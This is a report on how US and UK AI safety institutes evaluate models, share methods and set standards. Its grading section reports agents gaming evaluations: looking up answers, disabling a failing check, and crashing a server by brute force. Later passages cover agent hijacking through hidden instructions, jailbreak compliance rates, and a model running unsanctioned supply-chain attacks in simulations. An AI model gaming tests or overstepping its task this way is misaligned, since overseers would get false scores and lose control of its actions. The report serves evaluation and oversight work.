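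Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing effort that staff use to bring out a model's best performance. If they do it badly, a dangerous model can look safe. Even the choice of prompt can affect results. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, it used a prompt that the developer recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. For longer tasks, staff place the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. CAISI and UK AISI both tend to use simple scaffolds, which make models easier to compare, but an attacker with a better scaffold might get more out of the same model.

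The institutes measure computing effort in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens for each capture-the-flag challenge. It counts output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%, because an agent rereads its own history many times and each rereading takes little computation. A run with 200,000 tokens of output, one million of new input and ten million of total input would use 630,000 weighted tokens. UK AISI allows up to 100 million ordinary tokens for a run on its range and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A fixed budget can therefore understate what an agent can do, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that the effect is larger for newer models. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve needs to run the tests with a large token budget.

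### Grading and the problem of cheating

Staff run each task several times, since a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. Software does most of the grading, checking whether the model found the correct flag (a string hidden in a cybersecurity exercise) or whether its code passes a set of hidden tests. A second model often grades written answers, so its grading needs to be checked too.

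Automatic grading can credit a model for something it did not do. In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search its old evaluation transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and every command it ran, and had people confirm each successful case of cheating. Some agents had looked up the answer. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 found solutions online three times and its older model o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real faults in published software, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software that already contained the repair.

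Other agents exploited the grader. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 repair tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would have been useless in practice. In one case it disabled the check that was failing. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by using a particular flaw, but instead kept sending it random data until the server stopped responding. The grader recorded a success because the server was down.

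CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Its figures are a minimum because the search tool may have missed cases. The problem has probably grown since then. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Staff discover wrong scores by reading transcripts. A score can be too high because the model cheated, or too low because the sandbox lacked a program the model needed. Software can sort thousands of pages and flag the suspicious ones, but a person who understands hacking still has to judge whether an unexpected solution was cheating or just clever.

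### Where the findings go

The institute reports to the developer in confidence. The developer may then fix a weakness, delay the release or carry on as planned. NIST describes the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements", and both the testing and the developer's response are voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

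Some findings appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI contributed more to those models' safety, but developers choose what goes in the cards. CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the developers left out or that the government wanted to keep secret.

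After testing a model, an institute decides separately whether to publish the results. Institutes can publish freely about an open-weight model, but results on an unreleased one may reveal a company's secrets or help attackers. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July.

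### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known public work concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models as open weights. The first evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

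The differences in security were larger. CAISI tested the models against "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. When staff used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models' answers.

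Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, stating that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that it was not asserting a model's general superiority by including it, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. A jailbreak test can support a warning to companies that plan to use DeepSeek, but it cannot show that foreign models as a class are unsafe.

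There are also reasons to doubt how fair the comparison was. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is the right test for a company that would do the same, but people who use DeepSeek's own service may have extra filters between them and the model. In its later work on GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that tests through a vendor's service could give different results, especially for safeguards. The hijacking figure is a ratio, and NIST's announcement did not give the underlying rates, which could have been 1% and 12% or 5% and 60%. Cheating may also have helped the American models a little. The transcript review, which covered several of the same models and benchmarks, found three cases of GPT-5 looking up flags on Cybench and none of a DeepSeek model doing so, though three cases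 are far too few to explain the gap.

CAISI improved its method when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and it reported on the model in May. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two sets of tasks that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall score in the last row.

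| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
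| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | All five | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who have taken different exams. CAISI gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises with the model's ability. On the published scale, each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

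CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results on par with those of models only two months old. CAISI also found the model cheap for its ability. It cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more across the seven.

The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI combines the subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests, yet its overall score is almost 200 points lower. CAISI gives each of the five subjects equal weight, so the single test of abstract reasoning counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. This is defensible, but someone choosing a model for mathematics would rank the models differently. CAISI also uses one number to describe a model's ability, which works poorly when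 the model is strong in one subject and weak in another.

Outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's poor result on PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them. DeepSeek's cyber score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and inferred its results on the rest. UK AISI later gave some independent support for CAISI's finding of a lag behind closed models. It found that the cyber abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This lag is shorter than the one CAISI found, but it covers only cyber abilities. CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 implies a lag of about four months.

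### UK AISI's evaluations in 2026

UK AISI's public results focus on how the strongest models could help an attacker. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's tests of the Anthropic model around its announcement in April 2026. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

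OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close, finishing the range in 2 of 10 runs according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), or 3 of 10 according to UK AISI's later post. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI saw these abilities as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, leaving hacking out of the training is not enough to avoid them.

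The ranges are easier to attack than real company networks because nobody defends them and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute is now building ranges with active defenders, partly because the best models will soon finish the undefended ones too often for the results to show which model is better.

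UK AISI also tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete. Staff estimate how long an expert would need for each of a set of small cyber tasks, then find the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the figure had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above that trend, but the size of the jump is hard to measure because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

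*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, also found a jump. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. UK AISI can also use private tasks and early access to models, so a non-government evaluator could check its conclusions but not fully replace its tests.

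By autumn the institute was also measuring what models do without being told to. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Unlike a hacking challenge, such a test has to give the model a legitimate task and an opportunity to go beyond it.

### What ten runs can show

The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones 3 times in 10, and the later checkpoint finished it 6 times in 10. This does not necessarily mean that the model had become twice as good, because each run depends partly on luck. A language model's output is partly random, and one early mistake can ruin the attempt.

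Statisticians often express this uncertainty with a Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the institute repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true success rate. For 3 successes in 10, p is 0.3 and z² is 3.84. The middle of the interval is then 0.356 and the margin is 0.248 either way, so the interval runs from 11% to 60%.

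| Model version | Runs finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, later post | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 31% to 60%. Overlap alone does not prove that there is no difference, so the two results need a direct comparison. If both versions were equally good and finished nine of their twenty runs between them, chance would split the nine at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower also suggests this, but ten runs each are too few to rank the two versions firmly.

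More runs would narrow the margin of error, but slowly. A margin of m takes approximately z²p(1 − p)/m² runs. Near a success rate of 50%, a margin of ±10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 96 runs. (The Wilson formula itself gives 93.) Halving the margin to 5 points would take about 384. If the institute only wanted to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, about 42 runs of each version would give it an 80% chance of doing so.

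Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, so ten runs can use up to one billion and 96 runs up to 9.6 billion. The price depends mostly on how many tokens are new text. At CAISI's quoted list prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9.6 billion tokens would cost about $140 if all were input that the system had already stored, and about $33,000 if all were output. The actual cost falls between these figures, and the strongest closed models can cost much more per token.

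Staff time also grows with the number of runs. Assuming a specialist needs two hours to check each transcript, ten runs take 20 hours and 96 take 192, which is nearly five working weeks for one version of one model on one range. Good software could reduce that time, but an institute with several dangers to test in the few weeks before a launch will often still have to accept wide uncertainty intervals, which it can at least publish.

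Staff can learn more from each run by counting partial progress. An average of 22 steps out of 32 is more informative than a count of complete successes because it distinguishes a model that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 5. Staff can also run fewer trials by using the method in Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, which keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. For a typical evaluation of 200 questions with ten attempts at each, the paper reports removing 57% to 97% of the planned trials, which would leave 60 to 860 of the original 2,000. The method helps less with ten runs on a range, where uncertainty stays high throughout.

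### What a measurement institute adds

If UK AISI repeated The Last Ones 96 times, it would learn a lot about how a model performs on that test but much less about how it would perform on other company networks, because the model might happen to be good at exploiting this network's particular flaws. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one percentage without stating which they mean. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy, so even when one model clearly beats another on a benchmark, it can be unclear which would do better on new questions.

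NIST staff tested a way to estimate both, using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. They used generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences, which treat the questions as a sample and estimate their difficulty along with each language model's ability. This method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. It also revealed weaknesses in the benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the writers' ratings are unreliable.

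In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, to try to turn such lessons into general advice for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into choosing the objective and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. This order helps avoid the common mistake of picking a popular benchmark first and deciding afterwards what it measures. Princeton University researchers sent NIST their work on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Reliability matters to buyers because two agents with the same average score can differ in how predictably they fail.

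Developers have an interest in a good score, as the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's suggests, and rivals may not trust their methods, though some companies test their own models well. NIST has designed and run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of other organisations' AI systems since it began with automatic fingerprint matching in the late 1960s, according to its draft on its measurement work. In July 2026 it started another programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. It will begin with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

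UK AISI's largest contribution to other evaluators is probably Inspect, a free software package for building and running evaluations. It released Inspect in April 2024 and later added a library of ready-made tests. CAISI uses Inspect's standard agent in its own work and rebuilt ExploitBench in it. A shared package saves each institute from writing the same code and makes it easier for others to repeat a test with the same settings, but a fault in the software can affect several institutes' results.

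The later tools address problems that UK AISI encountered in its own evaluations. Inspect Scout searches transcripts, and Transect helps readers follow long transcripts and check their interpretations against what the agent did. HiBayES fits statistical models of the kind NIST recommends, and optstop applies Pilditch's stopping rule. All of them need upkeep because new models spend longer on their tasks and find new ways to cheat. The staff who see unreleased models first are well placed to know what the code must handle next, although someone outside government could maintain it.

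## How the institutes align tests and standards across countries

A developer that sells the same model in the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union may have to explain it to four governments, each with its own tests, guidance and vocabulary. Governments can reduce this duplication with common test methods, crosswalks or formal standards.

When institutes agree on a test method, a score from Singapore means the same thing in London, and the developer avoids repeated testing and arguments over conflicting results. A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another without changing either. A company that has followed one framework can use it to see how much of the other it has already done, which mostly saves staff time. A formal standard gives every country the same text. If customers and regulators in all four markets accept it, the developer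 needs only one set of procedures and perhaps one audit. This would save the most, but it requires far more people to agree.

### The international network

Most of the work on common test methods takes place in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. India is not a member. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) builds on a statement of intent from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. According to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the first meeting's priorities included synthetic content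 and the testing of foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many uses.

Members met in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, when they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announces that Britain now coordinates the network. CAISI, which hosted the San Diego meeting, put more weight on national interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI's aims in participating include practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The two accounts are compatible as long as members keep to technical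 questions, since they can agree on how to report a margin of error without agreeing on values.

The first agreements were technical. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus reached in San Diego. For example, members agreed that evaluators should state their objective in advance, make their tests repeatable in principle, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They left harder questions open, including what to test first when money is short, which results to keep secret, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. They planned to continue the discussion at the India AI Impact Summit.

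In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside a major machine-learning conference, and completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). The document builds on CAISI's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its most useful advice is that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings to find the best each model can do. It does not cover how to interpret results or test safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a focus of the network's next guidance.

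### The joint testing exercises

The network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0) and a benchmark in fourteen languages (MMMLU). Members wanted to learn what happens when three teams run the same test, and they knew that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

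The teams got different results, which Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives as follows.

| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score (%) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 | Four examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

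On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. If the software misses a correct answer, the model gets no credit, and a model that reaches the length limit may never give an answer. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the teams fixed these problems.

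On SQuAD 2.0, where there was no such error to correct, American staff spent more time improving their prompt and got an F1 score 9.4 points higher than the British one. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives. If all three governments had set a pass mark of 80%, the same model would have passed when the Americans tested it and failed when the British and Singaporeans did.

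Only the American team ran the multilingual benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team's prompts used worked examples in English for every language, which may explain part of the gap. Members concluded that they should involve native speakers.

The institutes' second joint exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan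 and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. A third model judged every answer, and human annotators then reviewed the answers in their own languages.

People rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, with only about half of at least one model's answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

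The judge model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge missed the help. One test question was whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample needed and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer and the human annotator rejected it, though reasonable people might side with either. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, so the disagreement rates include human inconsistency as well as the judge's mistakes.

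The third exercise switched from testing chat to testing agents. Members published the first results in July 2025 to accompany the Vancouver meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by UK AISI on cybersecurity.

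For the strand on fraud and leaks, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight, in nine languages. The list of languages added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Each agent received 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools. Some requests were plainly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions, or were easy to carry out unsafely, such as a request to post a list of tweets that included a password.

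The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the open one about 23%. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's analysts thought this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The analysts expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as the models improved.

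Two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time and were usually more lenient. Singapore's team had given the judge models the agents' full records, including every tool call. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, but some judge models passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

In the cybersecurity strand, staff from UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on the Cybench challenges and 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark. Each model attempted every task ten times under common settings, and the testers then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Both models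 gained little beyond one million tokens, but Mythos Preview could use far more, so testers need to recheck the limit for each generation of models.

Members also tested temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The statistical analysis in the report by Seah and colleagues finds that Model E did worse at higher temperatures, but the report's summary attributes the decline to Model F. The analysis is more likely to be right, because Model F had other settings that limited randomness. UK AISI's web page repeats the summary's claim, so a reader who relied on it would probably adjust the wrong model.

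In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later published exercise when they reviewed the network's work in November 2026.

### The agreement between the United States and Britain

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024, before the network existed, to share research and collaborate on testing. The agreement led to joint work on unreleased models, which the network's exercises did not include. The institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December, as NIST records in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. NIST still listed a memorandum with UK AISI among CAISI's agreements in March 2026.

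Joint testing is most useful in the short period before a launch. Each institute can test for the dangers it knows best, and the developer can work from one combined set of findings instead of two that may conflict. The teams can also catch each other's mistakes, as the three teams did in the pilot. However, the developer has to trust both governments with an unreleased model, and both institutes need staff available at the same time.

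### One row of a crosswalk

NIST and its partners have published crosswalks between the AI RMF and other texts, including Singapore's testing framework AI Verify and Japan's guidelines for business. The crosswalk with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, matters most to companies that want a certificate, because independent auditors can certify them against that standard but not against the AI RMF.

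Subcategory 5.1 of the AI RMF's Map function concerns the impacts of an AI system. Its closest counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 is clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, but a full match also includes clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, and clause 8.4, on when to repeat the impact assessment.

| Point | AI RMF, Map 5.1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests | Each identified impact, harmful or beneficial | Consequences for individuals, groups and societies | Close, but ISO does not single out benefits |
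| Likelihood and size | Both | Both, under the separate clause on risk assessment | Yes |
| Kinds of use | Expected use | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Partial |
| Evidence | Past uses, incident reports, outside feedback or other data | The organisation's choice | Partial |
| Written record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition | Not in this subcategory | At planned intervals and before significant changes | No |

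For Map 5.1, the online retailer's staff would estimate how often the refund agent will wrongly refuse customers and how much those customers will lose, and record both estimates with their evidence. They could reuse nearly all of this for ISO/IEC 42001, but they would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a trick that customers share online, and set a date for the next assessment. If each assessment took 40 hours from scratch and the additions took 10, the crosswalk would cut the total from 80 hours to 50.

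A gap in one row of the crosswalk does not mean that the whole framework omits the topic. The AI RMF covers periodic review under its Govern function, for instance, so a company that looked only at one row might write a procedure it already had. The crosswalk also does not make the AI RMF and the ISO standard equally demanding. An auditor can withhold ISO certification from a company that has no impact assessment, while NIST does not check whether companies follow the AI RMF.

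### How a formal standard passes through the committees

ISO and IEC develop AI standards in subcommittee SC 42, part of their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. ANSI, the American member, provides the subcommittee's secretariat. A project begins when members approve a proposal and enough of them promise to send experts. A working group then writes the text. Its convenor runs the meetings and decides when the group has reached consensus. The project editor turns proposals into wording and records the group's decision on each comment. Other experts draft clauses, supply technical evidence and object to what they think is wrong. They take part as individuals and do not cast their countries' votes.

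The national bodies comment on a committee draft and later vote on a draft international standard, with one vote each. To pass, the draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against would block it. If the draft passes, the text may go to a final vote.

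The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing standards for the EU AI Act through their own joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission asked them to cover subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself give a company this presumption.

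JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC text, so that developers do not have to follow a second standard, or write its own where the act requires something different. It wrote its own standard for quality management because the act regulates particular AI products, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's general management of AI. The members of CEN and CENELEC are European, so NIST has no vote in JTC 21. American companies can still send experts through the national committees of countries where they have subsidiaries.

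NIST wants its "zero drafts" to speed up the first stage, when a working group has a subject but no text, and to bring in people who would never join a committee. In March 2026 NIST planned to expand its two outlines into full drafts and revise them with outside help. A good draft could save a working group months of argument about scope and definitions, but it would not shorten the later stages. A standard that goes through all three later drafts spends at least 28 weeks out for comment or ballot: eight for the committee draft, twelve for the draft international standard and eight for the final draft.

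### Does a country that sends fewer experts lose influence?

Supporters of larger delegations argue that working groups settle most of a standard's content long before the vote. An expert who misses a meeting cannot object to a definition or offer a better one, and a country without editors or convenors has less say over the wording. The U.S. Department of Commerce has told CAISI to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards", but each country has only one vote, so the United States can only do that through drafting and persuasion.

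The argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it well. ISO publishes which countries belong to a committee and which body provides the secretariat, but not who attends the working groups. Outsiders can also learn little about government experts from the leadership data. ANSI is a private body that could keep the secretariat of SC 42 even if NIST sent nobody, and a secretariat is supposed to be neutral.

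The closest evidence comes from the network's exercises. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own methods. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this had the least control over those models. The records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any exercise, so national wealth alone does not explain how the roles were divided. It is unclear from the records whether members chose their roles, and an institute may lead because it was already the most capable.

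The American record, by contrast, suggests that good drafts and software can matter more than the number of people a country sends. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the cybersecurity strand used CAISI's published version of Cybench. The network's best-practice document also borrows heavily from NIST AI 800-2. Producing such work still requires skilled staff, and a country that stops producing it could keep its influence for a year or two through what it has already published.

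### Are national priorities too different for one method?

A common test must account for some differences between countries. The Canadian team that assessed the Cantonese answers found that a prompt about reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. For the Hindi tasks, Singapore's translators replaced Kenyan payment services with Indian ones. Annotators also noted that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where these would seem impolite, so a grader that looks for a plain "no" could miscount these indirect refusals.

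Governments also disagree about which risks matter. CAISI tests foreign models for Chinese Communist Party narratives, UK AISI has dropped bias from its remit, and the EU AI Act protects fundamental rights. No single list of harms would suit all three, and a government that accepted another's list could spend its limited testing time on risks it considers minor.

These objections apply to what the institutes test and what result they consider acceptable. A common method can still fix errors like those in the pilot's GSM8K test without settling any political dispute. The developer would still have to pay for local prompts and reviewers in each market, but it could run the tests with the same software and report the results in the same form.

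## What was cut: staff, budgets and leaders since 2025

NIST needs specialists to write guidance, test models and work with other countries, and it lost many of them in 2025. Accounts of the cuts often confuse reported plans and budget requests with what happened. In February 2025 news outlets reported a plan to dismiss up to 500 people at NIST. By January 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 positions, mainly because people accepted offers to leave, according to a senior NIST official. The White House also asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by more than a quarter, but Congress refused.

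### The dismissals reported in February 2025

On 19 February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST, about 15% of its roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The plan targeted probationary employees, who are typically in their first year and easier to dismiss than established staff. This seriously threatened the US AI Safety Institute, which was little more than a year old and had mostly probationary staff.

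About a week later, the institute's outlook had improved. Axios reported that layoffs had started in the Commerce Department, including at the NIST office that ran the CHIPS Act's subsidies for semiconductor factories. But people familiar with the matter thought the department might spare technical staff for now, including everyone at the AI Safety Institute. They said the institute was still working on the national-security risks of advanced models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

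The figure of 500 dismissals comes from anonymous sources describing a plan the administration was reportedly preparing in February, and is not a count of people who left. These accounts don't rule out job losses at the institute, but the institute survived. Lutnick renamed it that June, and it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September.

### How many people left, and by which route

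The administration also offered federal employees several ways to leave. In late January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, offered them "deferred resignation" in an email titled "Fork in the Road". Anyone who accepted could stop working and stay on the payroll for some months. NIST later offered early retirement and buyouts, which are payments for leaving voluntarily.

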